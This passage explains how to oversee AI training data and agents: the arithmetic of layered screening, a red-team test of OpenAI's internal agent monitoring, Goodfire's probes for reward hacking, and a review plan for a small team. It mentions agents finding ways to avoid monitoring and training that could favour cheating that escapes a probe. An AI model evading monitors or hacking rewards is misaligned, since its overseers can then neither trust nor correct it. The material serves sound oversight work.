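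Screening in layers makes human review possible because each layer reduces the amount of material, but the layers' misses add up. Suppose a million records contain 100 serious incidents, and a record reaches a person only if three successive layers flag it. Each layer flags 90 percent of the incidents and 5 percent of the harmless records that reach it. People receive about 198 records, including 73 incidents. They can read all of them in a day or two, but they never see the other 27 incidents. If the layers share a blind spot, the number of missed incidents could be much higher.

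Outside tests have found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using in July 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when they began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These tests help find gaps, but they don't measure how often the system misses ordinary incidents, because the testers were deliberately looking for weaknesses.

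Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time. Unlike a monitor that only reads text, such a probe could in principle detect cheating that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. But if developers include the probe's output in the reward, training may favour cheating that doesn't produce the signal.

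The British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't yet understand well, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. A team that relies on a monitor should therefore keep measuring how much it misses, most simply by having people read a random sample of the records it did not flag. If they read 1,000 and found nothing, there could still be about 3,000 recognisable incidents in a million such records.

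### An order of work for a small team

Suppose a team has 200 hours for reading before each round of training. At two minutes an item, it can read 6,000 items. A sensible order of work would be:

1. **Record where the data came from.** This takes little time when the team collects or generates the data and is often impossible afterwards. The record should name the model behind each synthetic dataset and the version of every filter.
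2. **Set aside real test data before generating anything.** The team should choose a few rare categories in which mistakes would be dangerous and collect about 80 cases for each. It should keep these out of training and compare every new model with the first one as well as the latest.
3. **Let external checks do what they can.** If a compiler, a calculation or a measurement can settle a question, people shouldn't spend their 200 hours on it.
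4. **Read 3,000 items from the riskiest part of the data.** If a recognisable flaw affects one item in 1,000 there, the team has a 95 percent chance of finding it.
5. **Read 1,900 items that the automatic filter barely accepted or barely rejected.** Errors in the filter are easiest to find near its threshold, and they show whether it is throwing out rare but valid cases.
6. **Read 1,000 items completely at random.** This is the only part of the reading that doesn't depend on the team's guesses about where a flaw might be.
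7. **Hide 100 known flaws among the other items.** If the reviewers find fewer of them than in the last round, the team should slow down and check each item more thoroughly, even if that means reading fewer.
8. **Test the trained model before using its output as new training data.** The team should include ambiguous tasks that reveal the model's default behaviour, and keep at least one monitor out of the reward. If the model fails, discarding its output at this point is much cheaper than tracing it through later generations.
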